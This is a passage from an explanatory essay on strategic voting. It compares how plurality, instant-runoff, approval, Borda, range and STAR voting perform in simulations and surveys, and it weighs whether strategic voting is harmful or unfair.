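Pons and Tricaud's model cannot answer the question either, because it assumes that all of the third candidate's supporters would gain equally if their second choice won. Those who refuse to switch may be the ones who care least about which of the top two wins, in which case refusing does them little harm. They may also get some satisfaction from voting for their favourite, which Bayesian regret and VSE leave out because both depend only on who wins.

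## What the comparison means for choosing a voting rule

The ranking of voting rules can depend on whether voters are sincere or strategic, so a fair comparison has to consider how people are likely to vote under each rule. The table illustrates this with Smith's simulations, converting the regret figures for four rules to VSE in the same two five-candidate settings as before.

| | Random utilities, sincere | Random utilities, strategic | Two issues, sincere | Two issues, strategic |
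|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 97% | 79% | 95% | 77% |
| Borda count | 91% | 53% | 90% | 52% |
| IRV | 78% | 39% | 76% | 39% |
| Plurality | 68% | 39% | 62% | 39% |

Plurality comes last in every column, tied with IRV when voters are strategic. But plurality with sincere voters scores 68%, which is higher than either the Borda count or IRV with strategic voters. A supporter of either plurality or IRV could therefore use results from the same study to favor their rule, by comparing its sincere score with the other's strategic score.

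Assuming the same voter behaviour under every rule prevents this trick, but it can also mislead, because voters gain much more from strategic voting under some rules than under others. Green-Armytage and colleagues argue that a rule's score under sincere voting predicts its performance less reliably when voters can often gain by voting insincerely. Range voting, for example, can be perfectly efficient with sincere voters but is highly vulnerable to strategy.

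The arbitrary frontrunners described earlier also lower Smith's strategic scores for some rules more than others. Strategic range voters give every candidate either the highest or the lowest score, so they can support a favourite who is not a frontrunner and still help the frontrunner they prefer, while strategic plurality voters have to choose between the two. More realistic polls would therefore probably narrow range voting's 40-point lead.

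### Does strategic voting turn IRV into plurality?

IRV and plurality have identical strategic scores because Smith's strategic voters elect the same candidate under both. Under IRV, these voters rank their preferred frontrunner first, even if they like another candidate better. The two frontrunners then receive all the first-place votes, so both reach the final round, and the one more voters prefer wins. Smith notes that the same argument applies to rules designed to elect the Condorcet winner.

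The argument still works if only 75% of voters behave this way, because the other candidates then share at most 25% of first-place votes. Either both frontrunners have more than 25% and reach the final round, or one has less than 25% and the other has more than half of all votes.

Smith cites data suggesting that 80% to 95% of Australian voters, who use IRV, put one of the two frontrunners first. But many of them may like a frontrunner best, so this is not necessarily the share who vote strategically. The Japanese research faced the same difficulty.

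The strategy also makes less sense under IRV than under plurality. A voter whose favourite has no chance can rank that candidate first and a frontrunner second. When the favourite is eliminated, the frontrunner receives the full vote. Smith acknowledges that nobody knows the best strategy for IRV in general and that the one in the simulations is not always best.

Deserting a favourite under IRV helps mainly when the favourite is strong enough to knock out a compromise candidate but too weak to win the final round. In election one, for example, B has the fewest first places under sincere rankings and drops out, B's 25 votes move to A, and A beats C by 60 to 40. C's 40 supporters slightly prefer B to A. If eight of them rank B first, A has 35 first places, B has 33 and C has 32. C then drops out, and B beats A by 65 to 35.

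C's supporters would need to know a lot about the race to see this opportunity. Supporters of IRV sometimes argue that its complexity will make people give up on strategy and vote sincerely. Dellis and Kröger (2024) found in a laboratory experiment that complexity did discourage strategic voting, but that voters tended to adopt a rule of thumb instead of ranking the candidates sincerely. Both of Smith's IRV columns may therefore describe real voters poorly.

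### How much voters can gain

Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki compared the incentives to vote strategically under plurality and IRV in a 2024 article, which they summarise in the JOP Blog post *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?* Using preferences from 160 election surveys with about 220,000 respondents, they calculated how much each voter would gain by casting the vote with the best expected result instead of a sincere one. They repeated the calculation with different assumptions about how precisely voters can predict the result and how many others vote strategically.

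When voters have fairly precise beliefs and few others are strategic, the average gain from voting strategically is about five times as large under plurality as under IRV. The gap widens when beliefs are less precise and strategic voting is more common. The main conclusions hold when the voting rule can affect people's preferences or the number of parties.

Eggers and Nowacki find that more voters can gain from strategic voting under IRV than under plurality when beliefs are precise and everyone else votes sincerely. The average gain across all voters is still much smaller under IRV, so each voter who can gain must gain very little. Most of these opportunities to gain disappear when beliefs are less precise or other voters are more strategic.

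Election one suggests why. Once eight of C's supporters have ranked B first under IRV, the other 32 have no reason to join them, because B already wins. Under plurality, every voter who leaves B lowers B's chances, which gives B's remaining supporters more reason to leave.

*The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an instant runoff voting election*, a later study, seems to disagree about the incentives. It finds that one vote is about as likely to decide the winner under IRV as under plurality, and suggests that the two rules may offer similar opportunities for strategy. The study counts only votes that change the overall winner, whereas Eggers and Nowacki also consider votes that change which candidate is eliminated in an earlier round. Similar pivot probabilities are also compatible with a large difference in what voters gain from insincerity, because a decisive vote can be sincere.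 In a two-candidate race, for example, a vote can easily be decisive, but nobody has a reason to vote insincerely.

Wolk and colleagues measured the incentives to vote strategically in simulated elections. They looked at the voter whose switch changed the winner, and divided that voter's gain by the difference in utility between the voter's favourite and an average candidate. They counted elections in which the strategy never changed the winner as zero.

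In election one under plurality, the decisive voter is a supporter of B who switches to A. This voter gets a winner worth 0.8 instead of 0. Their favourite is worth 0.4 more than the average candidate, so the incentive is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 200%. Under IRV, the decisive voter is a supporter of C who gets B, worth 0.3, instead of A, worth 0.2. Their favourite is worth 0.5 more than the average candidate, so the incentive is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 20%.

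Averages over many elections are much lower, because the strategy usually changes nothing.

| Rule | Strategy | Average incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Desert the favourite for a stronger candidate | 14% |
| Approval voting | Approve only the preferred frontrunner and anyone better | 10% |
| IRV | Rank a stronger candidate above the favourite | 3% |
| STAR voting | Exaggerate scores but keep the candidates in order | 2% |

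For the first three rules, these are the strongest incentives that Wolk and colleagues found. The ratio between plurality and IRV is close to the one that Eggers and Nowacki calculated from surveys, although the two measures are quite different. Smith/Minimax, a rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, discouraged every strategy tested. Smith/Minimax and STAR, the rule that Wolk's organisation promotes, also had the highest VSE.

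### Approval voting

Approval voting is a useful comparison because its ballot differs from a plurality ballot only in letting voters mark more than one candidate. In Lehtinen's simulations, it had high utilitarian efficiency whether voters were strategic or sincere, with sincere voters approving everyone they liked better than the average candidate. Plurality came close only when voters were strategic, knew how strongly others cared, and refused to switch to a second choice they hardly liked.

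The expected-gain equations from the introduction show one reason for the difference. A voter who prefers B to A and A to C always approves B, and also approves A if the expected gain from doing so is positive:

p(AC) × [u(A) − u(C)] > p(AB) × [u(B) − u(A)]

Under approval voting, a voter with utilities of 1 for B, 0.8 for A and 0 for C also approves A if a tie between A and C is more than a quarter as likely as one between A and B. Under plurality, the same voter switches from B to A only if a tie between A and C is more than 1.75 times as likely as each of the other two possible ties. If A is worth only 0.1, the thresholds rise to 9 under approval voting and 28 under plurality. A well-liked second choice therefore gets support much more easily under approval voting.

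Mistaken beliefs also do less damage under approval voting. In election two, voters wrongly believe that M cannot win, and under plurality L wins with 75 votes while M gets none. Suppose these voters keep that belief but use approval voting. If they think L and R are equally likely to win, each can approve every candidate who is better than the result they expect.

| | Candidates approved |
|---|---|
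| 45 supporters of M | M and L |
| 30 supporters of L | L and M |
| 25 supporters of R | R and M |

M wins with 100 approvals, against 75 for L and 25 for R. Even if the supporters of L and R approve only their favourites, M finishes second with 45 approvals, and voters can see that they were wrong to rule M out.

Voters still have to guess under approval voting. In election one, the 60 voters who dislike C can all approve both A and B and be sure of defeating C. But A's supporters may approve only A, to help A beat B. If B's supporters do the same, C wins with 40 votes, as in a sincere plurality election. Lehtinen considers this unlikely, because voters would have to be unrealistically confident about the race to all approve just one candidate for strategic reasons.

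More information does not always help. When the voters in Lehtinen's model learned how strongly others cared, approval voting became somewhat less efficient. Supporters of a weak candidate became so sure of losing that nearly all approved their second choice too, so their approvals no longer reflected how much they liked that second choice.

*Efficiency Comparisons of Voting Systems with Strategic Voting* (Hayes, 1987) describes a real election in which approval voting would have changed the winner. In 1985, the Institute of Management Sciences, a professional society, sent its members a test approval ballot along with the official plurality ballot, and about 85% of voters returned the test ballot.

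| Candidate | Official plurality votes | Approvals on the test ballot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 166 | 417 |
| B | 827 | 1,038 |
| C | 835 | 908 |

C won the official election by eight votes, but B was well ahead on approvals because 45% of C's supporters also approved B, while only 27% of B's supporters approved C. Members also ranked the candidates, and an estimate from those rankings had B and C exactly tied in a two-way vote. Approval voting therefore showed a difference in support that neither plurality nor a two-way vote would have shown. But the test ballots had no effect on the result, so members had no reason to withhold approval from a close rival.

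### The Borda count and small electorates

Hayes also compared plurality, approval voting and the Borda count in simulations with up to 125 voters and three to six candidates. Voters started with sincere votes and changed them whenever they could improve their expected result, until nobody wanted to change. They knew exactly how everyone else was voting, and their preferences were drawn from an impartial culture.

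With sincere voters and more than three candidates, the Borda count had the highest VSE, followed by approval voting and then plurality. Strategic voting raised plurality's VSE considerably in small electorates and lowered the Borda count's. Plurality still came last, but sometimes by very little. With four candidates and three voters, approval voting scored 89.1%, the Borda count 88.0% and plurality 87.9%.

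Plurality did even better by the majority standard. In most small electorates with strategic voters, it elected the Condorcet winner more often than the Borda count did, and approval voting came last. Plurality could therefore rank first or last in a study of small committees, depending on the welfare measure.

Strategic voting harms the Borda count in this model because sincere Borda scores are a good guide to total utility. With three candidates and random utilities between 0 and 1, a voter's first, second and third choices are worth 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on average, so each additional Borda point corresponds to 0.25 more expected utility. The sincere winner has the most sincere points, so a strategic vote that changes the result elects a candidate with fewer of them, or at best the same number. If the new winner has four fewer, the expected loss is one unit of utility.

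Plurality uses much less information about voters' preferences, so a strategic change of vote is more likely to help. Strategic voters also affect fewer candidates under plurality, where a voter who leaves a trailing candidate can only reduce that candidate's total. Under the Borda count, moving a rival down the ranking gives points to someone else, who may then become a threat and lead other voters to change their rankings too.

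These effects faded as the electorate grew, because Hayes's voters changed their votes only when a single vote mattered. The effects also depended on voters having nearly complete information. When voters knew the votes of only two-thirds of the electorate and there were more than about seven voters, the results were practically the same as with sincere voting.

The results also depended on voters starting from sincere votes. For elections with three voters and three candidates, Hayes found every equilibrium, including those that voters would not reach from sincere votes. Average VSE across all the equilibria was 98% for approval voting, 91% for the Borda count and 56% for plurality. Plurality depends much more than the other two rules on voters reaching a good equilibrium.

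### Do strategic gains justify keeping plurality?

The case for keeping plurality is stronger than its performance under sincere voting suggests. Lehtinen notes that the literature commonly calls it the worst of the widely used rules, which makes its popularity puzzling. His results partly support keeping it, since plurality can elect the best candidate very often when people vote strategically. He still considers approval voting better and recommends taking it seriously as a reform.

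Plurality also has practical advantages. The ballot is simple, and officials can add up results from each polling place. IRV needs a central count, because officials cannot tell which candidate to eliminate until they have combined all the first preferences. Wolk and colleagues, who favour replacing plurality, cite research suggesting that IRV may increase the number of invalid ballots.

The best argument for plurality is that strategic voters can make it work like a runoff. With three candidates and an accurate poll, it can then match the results of IRV with sincere voters, as it did in the German survey data.

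But this is also an argument for IRV, which produces those results without a poll or anyone having to desert a favourite. Plurality produces them only if voters identify the right frontrunners and enough of them vote accordingly. In Britain, fewer than 40% of the voters who stood to gain by deserting their favourite did so. A smaller number is sometimes enough, as in election one, but voters cannot count on it.

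The burden of guessing also falls on some voters and not others. Wolk and colleagues propose a test of equality that requires every possible vote to have an opposite vote that exactly cancels it. Plurality fails when there are more than two candidates. In election one, a supporter of A or B cannot fully cancel a vote for C, because that would require helping both A and B. A majority with two candidates has to work out which one to support, while a minority with one candidate doesn't. IRV also fails, while approval voting, range voting and STAR pass.

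Wolk and colleagues suggest that the need to back an "electable" candidate helps keep political leadership unrepresentative. They cite figures for 2019, when white men held 62% of elected offices in the United States but made up 30% of the population. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from plurality, because differences in money, incumbency and party recruitment could produce a gap under other rules too.

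### Which candidates stand

Welfare comparisons usually assume that the same candidates would stand under every rule. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) tested that assumption by measuring how often a candidate who cannot win could get a better result by joining or leaving the race. It compared eight rules using a spatial model, an impartial culture model and Americans' ratings of real politicians from 1968 to 2008.

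One of its examples has a right-of-centre candidate A, a left-of-centre candidate B and a left-wing candidate C.

| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 49% | A, B, C |
| 24% | B, A, C |
| 24% | B, C, A |
| 3% | C, B, A |

If everyone votes sincerely under plurality, A wins with 49% of the vote, although 51% of voters prefer B to A. C's supporters can elect B by voting for B instead. C can also bring about B's victory by withdrawing, which Green-Armytage calls strategic exit. Under IRV, neither step is necessary, because C is eliminated first and C's votes transfer to B.

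The same voters can exploit the Borda count in a different way. B wins if everyone is sincere, but A's supporters can elect A by ranking B last, below a candidate they like even less. Green-Armytage calls this strategy burying, and plurality and IRV are immune to it.

The Borda count can also reward a party for adding candidates. Suppose 55 voters prefer A to B and 45 prefer B to A. B's party then adds a second candidate, whom everyone ranks just below B. If voters give two points to their first choice and one to their second, B now wins by 145 points to A's 110, even though no voter has changed their opinion of A or B.

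In the simulations, plurality gave voters an incentive to abandon their favourite, and losing candidates an incentive to withdraw, more often than any other rule. The Borda count most often created an incentive to add candidates. Green-Armytage suggests that plurality's two incentives may explain much of Duverger's law, since small-party candidates have a reason not to stand and voters have a reason not to support those who do.

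Withdrawals can improve the result of an election, as C's would here. Party primaries serve the same purpose by choosing one candidate from a group with similar views. Simulations of sincere voting with many similar candidates may therefore exaggerate how often vote-splitting happens in real plurality elections. But the candidate who withdraws may be the best one, and VSE does not measure that loss.

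The effect can build up over time. Green-Armytage and colleagues, like Quinn, argue that habitual strategic voting protects the two established parties from challengers, even when the challengers are better. They add that politicians who expect little competition have less reason to perform well.

The voting rule also affects which voters candidates try to please. Ogren (2023), in *Candidate Incentive Distributions*, found in simulations that IRV encourages candidates to appeal to a wider range of voters than plurality does, but still rewards them much more for pleasing their base than for winning over opponents. STAR and rules that elect the Condorcet winner produced the most balanced incentives. The differences grew with the number of candidates and shrank when voters were strategic. (Ogren is also one of the authors of the STAR study with Wolk and Quinn.)

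### Is strategic voting wrong?

Encouraging strategic voting counts against a voting rule only if strategic voting does some harm, and Laiho argues that researchers often take the harm for granted. By February 2026, nearly 50 American jurisdictions had adopted ranked-choice voting, the usual American name for IRV, and its supporters often say that it reduces strategic voting. Laiho thinks that anyone who uses a measure of vulnerability to strategy in such a debate should explain what is wrong with strategic voting and show that the measure captures it.

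Green-Armytage found that range voting was among the rules most often vulnerable to strategy, and that IRV was the least often vulnerable. Yet in Smith's simulations, range voting with strategic voters did slightly better than IRV with sincere ones, at 79% against 78%. How often voters can exploit a rule is therefore a poor guide to how much harm strategic voting does. Lehtinen draws a similar conclusion and proposes that researchers ask how beneficial strategic voting is under each rule instead of how common it is.

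The political theorists Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees go further in *In Praise of Manipulation* (2008), arguing that democrats should not worry about strategic voting. They answer two objections, that it is insincere and that it makes collective decisions less transparent. They reply that some manipulation is sincere and that a lack of transparency is often a virtue in a democracy.

The first reply works well for plurality. A supporter of B who votes for A to stop C does want A to beat C, and voters are asked only to choose a candidate, not to say whom they like best. Burying is harder to defend, because a voter who ranks a strong rival last supports a candidate they don't want to win.

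The reply about transparency is less convincing for public elections. Green-Armytage and colleagues argue that elections also communicate what people want, and that strategic votes make the message less accurate and the result less legitimate. In election two, a newspaper report that M received no votes would mislead readers about what the electorate wanted. Under approval voting, the same voters could have shown their support for M without losing their influence over the choice between L and R.

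Strategic voting also raises a question of fairness, because some people are better placed to do it than others. Eggers and Vivyan found that in Britain, older and richer voters are more likely to desert their favourite candidate when it helps them. Defenders of strategic voting can reply that everyone is free to do the same, and that sincere plurality is also unfair because a majority can lose by splitting its votes between two good candidates. But if the average gain from strategy is five times as large under plurality as under IRV, people who vote sincerely out of principle or lack of information give up much more under plurality.
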